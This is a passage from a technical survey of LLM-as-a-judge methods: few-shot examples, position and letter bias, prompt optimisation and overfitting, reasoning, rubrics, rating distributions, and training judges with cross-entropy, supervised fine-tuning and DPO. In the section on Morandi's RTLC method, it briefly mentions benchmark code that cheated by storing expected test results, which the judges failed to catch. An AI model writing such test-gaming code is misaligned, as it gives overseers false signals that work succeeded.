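| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
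| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 95.8 |

Retrieved examples beat random ones on four of the nine models, and scored 0.4 points higher on average across all nine. With 200 items, a score near 90 has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The fixed set beat the retrieved examples on six models, though it may just have been a good set. Retrieval also requires an embedding model and a prompt that changes with every call, and these results do little to justify the extra complexity.

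Whether the prompt included examples at all made a bigger difference. Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gained between 4 and 9 points from every kind of example, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost between 5 and 13 points. A developer who moves a prompt from a large model to a cheaper one should therefore test the examples again.

Retrieval may work better if the pool contains judgments about the same request. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave judges human annotations of other responses to the same request and asked them whether a new response leaked private information or left out something it should have included. Every pair of judges agreed with each other more when they had the annotations, and their verdicts moved closer to the researchers' own labels on 30 test items. Few deployed judges would have this advantage, because most new requests have no human annotations.

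It also matters who labelled the examples. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment with examples from a different annotator, keeping everything else the same, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Examples labelled by another person were apparently no more useful than no examples. If a judge is supposed to apply one organisation's standard, examples from a general preference dataset may not help.

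Hard or disputed cases seem useful as examples because they show where the line falls between better and worse responses, but disputed labels are also more likely to be wrong. Krishnan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had a model turn 20 labelled pairs into written rules, put the rules in a chatbot's prompt, and compared its responses with those of a chatbot fine-tuned on about 1,000 pairs. They chose the 20 pairs either at random or by automatic quality scores, and one of the sets chosen by score was made up of pairs whose two responses scored almost the same.

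When the rules were written as a descriptive paragraph, randomly chosen pairs worked best. The chatbot with the rules then won 69.8% of comparisons, against 51.6% with closely matched pairs. When the rules were a numbered list, the chatbot did better with closely matched pairs, winning 58.4% of comparisons against 46.6% with random ones. Using more than 20 pairs didn't reliably help. On one dataset about factual honesty, the win rate was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40. Swings this large suggest that it is worth trying several random sets before concluding that one way of choosing examples is better.

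### Balancing labels, positions and letters

If response A wins in seven of eight examples, the judge may learn to answer A. The developer can easily prevent this by swapping the two responses in some examples and changing their labels, so that four favour A and four favour B. The examples favouring A should not all come first. Length is also worth checking, because the judge could learn to prefer longer responses if they win in all eight examples.

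A prompt also needs examples of ties. He et al. split each judgment into two questions. The first prompt asked whether the person would have a preference, and half its examples were neutral. If the model predicted a preference, a second prompt asked which response the person would choose, with equal numbers of A and B among the examples. A single example can't be balanced this way, which may be why using one example did slightly worse than using none.

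Models can also favour a letter regardless of where it appears. Song and colleagues asked three models to pick a symbol at random from a list and found clear preferences for particular symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly favoured options near the end of the list. GPT-4o's choices depended more on the symbol than on its position.

The usual swap test can't separate position bias from letter bias, because moving a response from first to second place also changes its letter from A to B. Song and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations of order and lettering. GPT-4o's verdicts changed when only the letters were swapped.

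A short calculation shows when the four arrangements are necessary. Suppose a judge's score in favour of a response is its true preference q, plus p if the response comes first and s if it has the letter A, and minus the same amounts if not. The ordinary two orders give

q + p + s and q − p − s,

which average to q. If the biases simply add up like this, averaging the scores from two runs removes both, and the other two arrangements are useful only for finding out which bias is larger.

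### Adding reasons to the examples

A label records what a person chose but not why, and two people may choose the same response for different reasons. He and colleagues had annotators watch replays of their own sessions and explain their decisions aloud. The researchers then compared examples that contained only labels with examples that also contained these explanations, a log of clicks and reading times, or both.

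| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Labels and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Labels, reasons and interface log | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Adding people's reasons to the examples helped on both tasks, most clearly on helpfulness, where labels alone barely improved on the zero-shot result of 49.6%. Adding the interface logs lengthened the prompts and made predictions worse. Collecting reasons took about five times as long per item as collecting logs, so a developer might ask for reasons only on the few pairs that will go in the prompt. Reasons given after the fact may not describe how people decided, but they can still help a model predict the decision.

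The best combination was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues picked this combination out of 64 by its results on the test items.

The format of the examples also determines when the judge writes its reason. Song and colleagues' template put the rating before the reason, so the reason could not affect the rating. If the judge is supposed to reason first, the reason should come first in the examples too. Reasoning can also replace examples, an alternative that *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests on Qwen3 models.

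### Automatic prompt optimisation

A developer can have a program search for examples and wording instead of choosing them by hand. The program tries a prompt on labelled cases, measures the errors, produces new versions and keeps those that score best. One popular method, GEPA, has a language model read the judge's output on these cases and propose changes to the instructions. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well on different cases, so it can retain one that works on an unusual case even if its average score is lower. Other methods change only the examples, adding, removing or replacing one at a time to search for the best set.

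In Es's test, the optimised prompt beat the original on seven of nine models, and GPT-4o gained 12 points. But GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each lost about 33 points. Omar and colleagues used GEPA only on open models. With GEPA, 18.8% of combinations passed their test, compared with 19.8% with an ordinary prompt that asked for reasoning.

Some reported successes are hard to interpret. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used GEPA on a judge prompt and measured how well different models agreed with each other. With the original prompt, GPT-4.1-mini gave every case the same label, so its kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0. The new prompt fixed this and raised kappa to 0.745, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either agrees with people.

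*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared its judge with human scores. Adding labelled examples raised its measure of agreement from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test had only ten samples, so a few changed scores could account for the gain.

An optimiser can also turn labelled pairs into rules, as Krishnan and colleagues did. They tested the rules by having a judge count how many each response satisfied and choose the one with the higher count. On held-out pairs from five datasets, average accuracy was 80.6% with the rules and 77.3% without. The whole gain came from a dataset on secure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On the other four, the average fell by about a point. Written rules may help mainly when a judge isn't already applying the right criteria. *Becoming Experienced Judges*, by Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), goes further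 by letting a judge build up reusable advice as it works through new cases.

The search can use many tokens. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested five optimisers, alone and in combination, on judges that rated customer-service conversations from 1 to 5. Each judge processed 500 conversation turns, with up to six rounds of optimisation during the run. For Gemma 4, the most accurate setup used about 18.7 million tokens. A larger version of the same method used 26.3 million and did no better. No method was best for both Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4-nano, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one model will be best for another.

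### Overfitting the prompt

A prompt can overfit even though no weights change. Suppose a developer tests 13 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 75%, on 50 development pairs. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or about 6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 13 scores will on average be about 1.7 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt will seem about 85% accurate. In practice the prompts will make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an optimiser may test hundreds of prompts, which increases it.

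In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a judge that rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reported the facts it was based on. They repeatedly adjusted the prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's ratings closer to human ratings on 540 texts. Then they tried the finished prompt on 108 new texts, with DeepSeek and with other models.

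They measured agreement with a *weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)²

O_ij is the share of texts that the person rated i and the judge rated j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

| Judge | Texts used for tuning | New texts |
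|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the new texts. The other models did about as well as before, so the texts were not simply harder. DeepSeek was also the only model whose mistakes had guided the changes to the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits this pattern, although 108 texts is a fairly small sample.

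Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models report false facts less faithfully than true ones, and the choice of judge affected their main result. Kimi K3 rated texts about false facts 0.049 points lower than texts about true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.177 points lower. The 108 new texts gave the researchers more reason to distrust the larger figure.

Testing a tuned prompt on held-out pairs from the same source doesn't show how well it will work when the cases change. Kleinkop and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by abruptly altering the mix of human scores partway through their runs. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-nano, an optimised rubric had reduced the judge's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. Just after the change, the error with the optimised rubric was 12% larger than with the original prompt. It fell only after further optimisation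 on new labels, and ended 25% below the original prompt's error.

Prompts with optimised examples held up better in some of these tests. In the same kind of run with Gemma 4, one method that searched for examples reduced the error by 39.7% before the change and 39.5% just after it. With GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller version of the search still beat the original prompt after the change, but its advantage before the change was only 10.5%. Kleinkop and colleagues had immediate human scores for every conversation, which a deployed judge would rarely have. A developer who tunes a prompt therefore needs to keep collecting some new human scores to notice when the prompt stops working.

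## Adding reasoning and written criteria to the prompt

Besides labelled examples, a developer can give a judge's prompt an instruction to reason before the verdict, a rubric, or a reference answer. None of these three additions needs labelled pairs, and each targets a different kind of mistake.

A model that has to answer with just a letter must work out its verdict in the step that produces that letter, so it can't check anything first. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, it can redo a calculation or check an answer against each instruction, then use the result in its verdict. *Reasoning models* do this by default because their developers trained them to write a long chain of thought, often called thinking, before they answer.

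A rubric is meant to stop a judge from applying the wrong criterion, such as rewarding a friendly tone when the developer cares about accuracy. A reference answer, which is a good answer to the same request, supplies knowledge the judge lacks. For example, a judge without information about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017 may wrongly choose the longer answer, but it can compare both answers with a reference that mentions the referendum.

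### Three small models with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares these additions with labelled examples. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Thinking can be switched on or off in these models, so the same weights can judge with or without it. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

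With thinking off, the researchers tried a basic prompt, then added three, five or seven labelled examples, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried a majority vote over three verdicts. With thinking on, they used only the basic prompt. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in percent and its estimated computation as a multiple of the basic prompt's.

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
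|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.00 |
| 3 examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.74 |
| 5 examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.83 |
| 7 examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.28 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.42 |
| Vote over three verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.00 |
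| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.82 |

Adding seven examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by 4.5 points at 8.16 times the computation, while thinking raised it by 10.5 points at 1.82 times. The first three examples produced two-thirds of the gain from examples. A rubric or a reference answer did better than seven examples with much less computation, though the estimate for references leaves out the computation Claude used to write them.

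The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of thinking, because it counts computation and not price. Examples add input tokens while thinking adds output tokens, and providers usually charge more for output. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's output tokens at six times the price of its input tokens. At that ratio, and if computation is roughly proportional to tokens, thinking would cost about 3.4 times as much as the basic prompt and seven examples about 4.8 times, a much smaller gap than the one in computation. Caching the examples would narrow the gap further, but thinking would still gain more than twice as many points of accuracy.

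Thinking raised the average by about 10 points at all three sizes, but even with it the smallest model, at 0.6B, wasn't usable. It scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than random guessing. This was partly because it often failed to give a verdict in the required format, for example on 7% of the hard chat pairs.

Thinking helped mostly on difficult pairs. On ordinary chat, the 4B model was right both with and without thinking on 93% of pairs, so thinking could hardly help. On hard chat, it was right only with thinking on 22.5% of pairs and only without it on 4.0%. On reasoning, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. Across 23 languages, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, but accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 94%.

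Thinking made the 4B model more consistent too. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, swap error fell from 16.6% to 8.7%. The researchers also inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, and had another model make the worse answer longer. This table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same:

| What changed | Thinking off | Thinking on |
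|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim about majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claim about which system or person wrote an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Claim about the writer's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant story about an assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Length remained the biggest problem, since padding the worse answer still changed about one verdict in six. On hard chat, claims about who wrote an answer changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off.

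### What rubrics and references add

Thinking led elsewhere, but not on safety. The 4B model reached 95.3% accuracy on safety with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the gap was larger for the 1.7B model (84.5% against 71.7%). The researchers report that rubrics won at every size, but the 0.6B model's safety accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with a rubric. Seven labelled examples beat thinking on safety at all three sizes. This is probably because safety labels follow a policy, such as when to refuse and how much to explain, that a judge can't work out by reasoning alone.

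The rubrics may also have revealed some of the correct answers. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and in the one for dangerous requests they specified that refusing is the correct behaviour, which nearly gives the judge the label. A deployed judge would first have to determine whether a request is dangerous, so a general safety rubric would probably help less.

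Lail and Markham tested much shorter criteria on newer models with reasoning turned off. They used RewardBench 2, in which the judge must pick the best of four responses, and had each model rate the responses one at a time from 1 to 10. Adding one sentence about what matters in a category raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. Accuracy on safety rose from 87.3% to 90.6%. The largest improvement was in maths, where a sentence about valid steps and correct final answers raised accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2%.

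The same sentence had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose maths accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.1%. When Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per response, maths accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, which is probably too large a drop to be noise even with only 183 maths cases. Claude's overall accuracy still rose slightly. Because an average can hide a drop in one category, each criterion is worth testing separately on each category and model. A rubric also leaves the weighting of criteria to the model, unless the developer fits the weights to labels.

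Reference answers raised the scores of the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models by 8.6 points each on reasoning, where an answer is often either right or wrong, but the 0.6B model lost about a point. On hard chat, the 4B model gained about 10 points and the 1.7B model about 3. A reference also makes the verdict depend on the quality of one answer. If the reference contains an error, or if a request has many good answers, the judge may penalise a response for differing from it.

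Explanations of answers in the judge's prompt should not come from the model being evaluated. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the reasoning behind each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning to find mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the judges accepted more wrong answers than they did without the reasoning.

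### Using the whole distribution of ratings

Thinking isn't the only way to get more out of a judge. When a model rates a response, it gives every possible rating a probability, and a judge that only writes down the most probable rating discards the rest. Suppose a judge rates two responses separately, with these probabilities:

| Rating | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
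| 7 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Most probable rating | 7 | 7 |
| Mean rating | 7.35 | 6.80 |

The most probable rating is 7 for both responses, which makes a tie. The mean weights each rating by its probability:

mean = Σ k × P(k)

The first response scores 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.35 and the second scores 6.80, so the first wins.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on four models and two sets of labelled pairs. It tested ratings of one response at a time, ratings of both responses in one prompt, and direct pairwise verdicts. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

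For single ratings, nearly all of the gain from using the mean rating instead of the most probable one comes from breaking ties. Without written explanations, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the right winner on 72% of those pairs. Wang and colleagues counted a tie as half right, so breaking these ties should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%.

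A pairwise judge that chooses between A and B rarely ties in a single run, but it can tie across two runs if its choice changes when the responses swap places. In the Catalonia example, the referendum answer might get a probability of 0.9 in first place and 0.4 in second. The two written verdicts cancel out, but the average probability of 0.65 still favours the referendum answer. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B choose A, B or a tie after a short explanation, combining the written verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities first and then picking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%, so the judgments that flipped still contained useful information about which response was better.

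If a provider hides the probabilities, the developer can estimate the same mean by sampling several ratings and averaging them. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight ratings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost, and averaging three gave about 70% of the gain. The share of cases with ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Because the test counted every tie as wrong, much of the improvement may have come from breaking ties. This would also explain why a vote over three pairwise verdicts improved the 4B Qwen3 model by only 0.9 points.

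Averaging also made examples less useful. Adding a previously scored example to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by one or two points with a single rating, but by only 0.2 points with an average of eight. The more recent *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) also supports using the distribution of ratings, which it found usually did better than the top rating alone, though the best way to combine several judges' distributions depended on the task.

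### When a written explanation makes a judge worse

Wang and colleagues also ran every judge with and without a short explanation before the verdict. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when they used the mean:

| Judge | Single ratings, with explanation | Single ratings, without | Pairwise verdicts, with explanation | Pairwise verdicts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
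| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

For single ratings, removing the explanation improved accuracy by 6.5 points on average. Wang and colleagues argue that writing an explanation makes the model commit to one line of reasoning and lose its initial uncertainty. If the judge in the example above first writes that each response is solid with minor gaps, it may then assign a probability of 0.98 to a score of 7 both times. The two means would be almost equal, and the judge's slight preference for the first response would disappear.

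The measured distributions fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's single ratings was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Removing the explanation also helped much less when the researchers used only the most probable rating, with an average gain of 1.4 points. Explanations therefore mainly hurt judges that use the full distribution of ratings.

For pairwise verdicts, by contrast, all three smaller models did worse without an explanation, and Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge, fell to about chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses in a single step is too hard for a small model. Asking for a rating of each response in the same prompt largely solved this problem. With that format, Llama reached 76.8% without an explanation, compared with 74.2% when it explained a pairwise verdict. GPT-4o could compare the responses directly,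 and leaving out the explanation improved its results on RewardBench but made them slightly worse on MT-Bench.

These experiments used one explanation prompt per format and one chain of thought per verdict. Sampling several chains can restore some of the lost spread. Lail and Markham's prompt asks for a short explanation before each rating, so each of their eight ratings follows a different explanation. Their results suggest that explanations and averaging can work together, although they did not test a version without explanations.

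### Teaching the topic before judging

Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, combined a more structured chain of thought with several samples. The name stands for research, teach-to-learn and critique, and the method has three stages:

1. A fixed prompt tells the judge to study the material, explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in its explanation, and then simplify it. This stage only prepares the prompt and doesn't call the model.
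2. The judge answers this prompt ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. The same model reads the original question and all ten answers, criticises each one, and gives a final verdict.

Morandi tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Accuracy was 64.6% with an ordinary prompt, 74.0% with one teaching answer, 77.7% with a majority vote of ten teaching answers, and 78.6% with the final critique.

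The ordinary prompt told Claude to reply with only A or B. The 9.4-point gain from the teaching prompt therefore includes the benefit of letting Claude reason at all, and Morandi estimates that about 3 points came from a stricter output format. In a pilot, the teaching prompt beat a plain instruction to think step by step and two other prompts by 3 to 7 points. But the pilot used only 50 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 6 points.

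The evidence for the critique is weaker still. The critique added 0.9 points over the majority vote, or about three pairs. Morandi also reports that the critique and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs and that the critique was right on 18 of them. A split of 18 to 6 would have added 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, so the two results are inconsistent. Neither the vote nor the critique can remove a mistake that all ten answers share. For example, some pairs included code that cheated by storing the expected test results, and all ten answers missed it.

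Morandi puts the cost at about 4 times that of the ordinary prompt for one teaching answer and 47 times for the full method. The paper describes these as multiples of output tokens, but they fit total tokens much better. The ordinary verdict has 5 output tokens and a teaching answer has about 480, which is 96 times as many. At typical prices, the real cost multiples would be well above those stated. The full method also took about 13 seconds per pair, compared with 1.2.

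Changing the model may help a developer more than adding reasoning or written criteria to the prompt. The best judge in Norman and colleagues' study matched 96% of JudgeBench's labels, compared with 78.6% in Morandi's, though the two studies may not have used the same pairs.

### Whether the older finding holds for reasoning models

Wang and colleagues tested short explanations from models not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to current practice by testing Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with thinking on and off. On pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, thinking clearly improved accuracy in maths and coding, but in safety and knowledge it improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it.

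Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better response was obvious, and hurt when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the request. These models had learned to reason by solving problems and had no special training as judges. Some developers now add such training.

The older finding is therefore only partly right. A chain of thought can still make a judge worse, especially when it rates single responses and the task needs little checking. But turning thinking off for pairwise comparisons of maths or code would be a mistake. Feng and colleagues likewise found that removing explanations from close comparisons made some judges much less consistent and others more consistent.

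There is less evidence on the largest current models. Lail and Markham turned reasoning off and did not check whether their gains would hold with it on. In Kochelka and colleagues' test of faithfulness ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people more at high reasoning effort than at low effort on the texts used for tuning, but not on new texts. Zhang and colleagues found that the possible gain from reasoning shrank as models grew, because larger models already judged well without it.

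Reasoning models make it harder to use the probability distribution over verdicts. Some have no option to turn thinking off, so their first tokens are reasoning rather than a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with a limit of ten output tokens, and these models used up the limit before reaching a verdict. A developer has to let the model finish reasoning before reading the probabilities, and by then nearly all the probability may be on one answer.

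Thinking also uses many more tokens than the first Qwen3 study's figure of 1.82 suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.4 to 11.2 times as many with the 4B model, depending on the dataset. The difference seems to arise mostly because the first study's figure includes the computation for reading the prompt, which is the same with or without thinking. That study's estimates for output alone range from 3.6 to 7.3 times.

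One option is to turn thinking on only for comparisons where it is likely to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to make this choice from embeddings of the request and the two responses. The router maximises the expected share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. On data like its training data, it matched or beat the accuracy of thinking on every comparison, at about half the cost.

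A router can exceed its budget if new requests differ from its training data. To prepare their router for a less favourable mix of requests, Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight during training to pairs with high costs or poor accuracy. With an average budget of four times the cost of a judgment without thinking, the 8B model reached 90.0% across the three benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for the best competing router. But Zhang and colleagues' router needed 40,000 labelled pairs for training, so a developer without labels would have to use a simpler rule to switch thinking on or off, such as one based on the type of request.

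## Training a judge on labelled comparisons

A developer with thousands of labelled pairs can also use them to change the judge's weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a base model, which is the model that training starts from.
2. Gather pairs of responses with labels, and set some aside for development and testing.
3. Put each training pair in the data twice, with the responses in opposite orders.
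4. Choose an objective, a formula that measures how well the model's output fits the label.
5. Train the model, saving a copy of its weights, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.
6. Pick the checkpoint that does best on the development pairs, then run it on the test pairs.

### Choosing the model and the pairs

Choosing a better base model can improve a judge more than training does. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many judges on JudgeBench by consistent accuracy across both response orders. Qwen3-8B scored 52.3% with only a prompt, while J1-8B, which other researchers had trained from the older Llama-3.1-8B, scored 42.0%. It therefore makes sense to test several models with only a prompt before choosing one to train.

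A developer can also start from a model already trained as a general judge. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, 2025) built a family of such judges called SFR-Judge. They then trained the 8B version on 12,500 more pairs, in which the answers had to stay faithful to a supplied document. It scored 55.6% on a benchmark for this kind of comparison, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from, scored 45.2% after the same extra training.

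Human labels are expensive, so many researchers build pairs in which they already know which response is better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 such pairs in *J1*. For 17,000 chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. A judge trained on pairs like these may learn to spot answers that are slightly off-topic without learning to compare two good ones.

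de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, controlled the difficulty of their pairs. They took medical answers and introduced errors, for example by changing a number in a clinical calculation, then ranked the altered answers by how far they were from the truth. Their best judge was right on 90% of the pairs that were furthest apart in this ranking and 69% of the closest ones. Close pairs are probably the better preparation for a judge that will compare strong models.

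### Cross-entropy on the verdict

A pair of responses from PandaLM, a human-labelled test set, can show how the four main objectives work. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) discuss the pair in detail in *JudgeLRM*. The request is for study notes on the history of the USA. Response A uses the phrase "tumultuous and tumultuous history" twice and dates the country's founding to 1775. Response B lists 14 dated events, from the founding in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933. All three annotators chose B.

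The simplest objective trains the model to output the label and nothing else. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −log P(B | x),

where x is the prompt with the request and both responses. If the base model gives B a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The training step raises B's logit in proportion to 1 − P(B), so the push is seven times as strong at 0.3 as at 0.9. In the copy with the responses swapped, the label is A.

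This objective needs only pairs and labels, and the finished judge answers with a single token. However, the judge isn't trained to check anything before it decides, and the results vary a lot. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained two models this way on HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 77.4% to 83.5%, but Llama-3-8B's fell from 68.8% to 54.6%. Llama still got 88% on ordinary chat but did worse than chance on hard chat, safety and reasoning. The same objective raised Llama's accuracy to 72.2% when the training data was HH-RLHF, so the drop may be specific to one combination of model, data and settings.

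### Supervised training on written judgments

The model can instead learn to write a whole judgment, with reasons followed by a verdict. Human datasets rarely include such reasons, so a stronger model, called the *teacher*, usually writes them. The loss is the same as before, averaged over all T tokens of the judgment y:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

For the history pair, the teacher might write that A is repetitive and gets the founding date wrong, that B gives specific and accurate events, and that B is better. A program keeps this judgment because its verdict matches the label, and would have discarded it if the teacher had chosen A. Researchers call this filter *rejection sampling*. It is a weak check on the reasons because a teacher that guesses between A and B will pass half the time.

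The verdict also has little weight in training when judgments are long. In a judgment of 200 tokens, it is one token and contributes only 0.5% of the terms in the loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore added training examples that contain only a verdict. Without these examples, SFR-Judge-8B's average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote reasons during testing.

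A teacher's writing also differs from the student's. The student learns to continue the teacher's text but in use must continue its own, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) avoids this by training the model on judgments it wrote itself. The model judges each pair several times, and a program randomly keeps one of the judgments with the correct verdict.

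Xu and colleagues used a similar method on 2.5 million examples to train their FARE judges. In each round, the current model wrote four judgments for each new example and was trained on one correct judgment per example. The next round started from the updated weights. They dropped any example on which all four judgments were wrong, which removes some mislabelled pairs but also some of the hardest pairs.

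### Direct preference optimisation

Supervised training shows the model only good judgments. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also uses bad ones. Each training example has a prompt x, a judgment y_w with the right verdict and a judgment y_l with the wrong one. The loss is

L = −log sigmoid( β [ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] ).

π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss again uses the Bradley-Terry model. A judgment's score is β times the log of π/π_ref, the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. The loss is low when the right judgment scores well above the wrong one.

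For the history pair, y_w might be the judgment above and y_l one that picks A for its broad overview. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, then with β = 0.1 the score difference is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

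The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can fall even while the right judgment becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the wrong one falls faster. Wang, Xu and colleagues add the supervised loss on y_w to prevent this, as do Huang and colleagues. When Huang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 2.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

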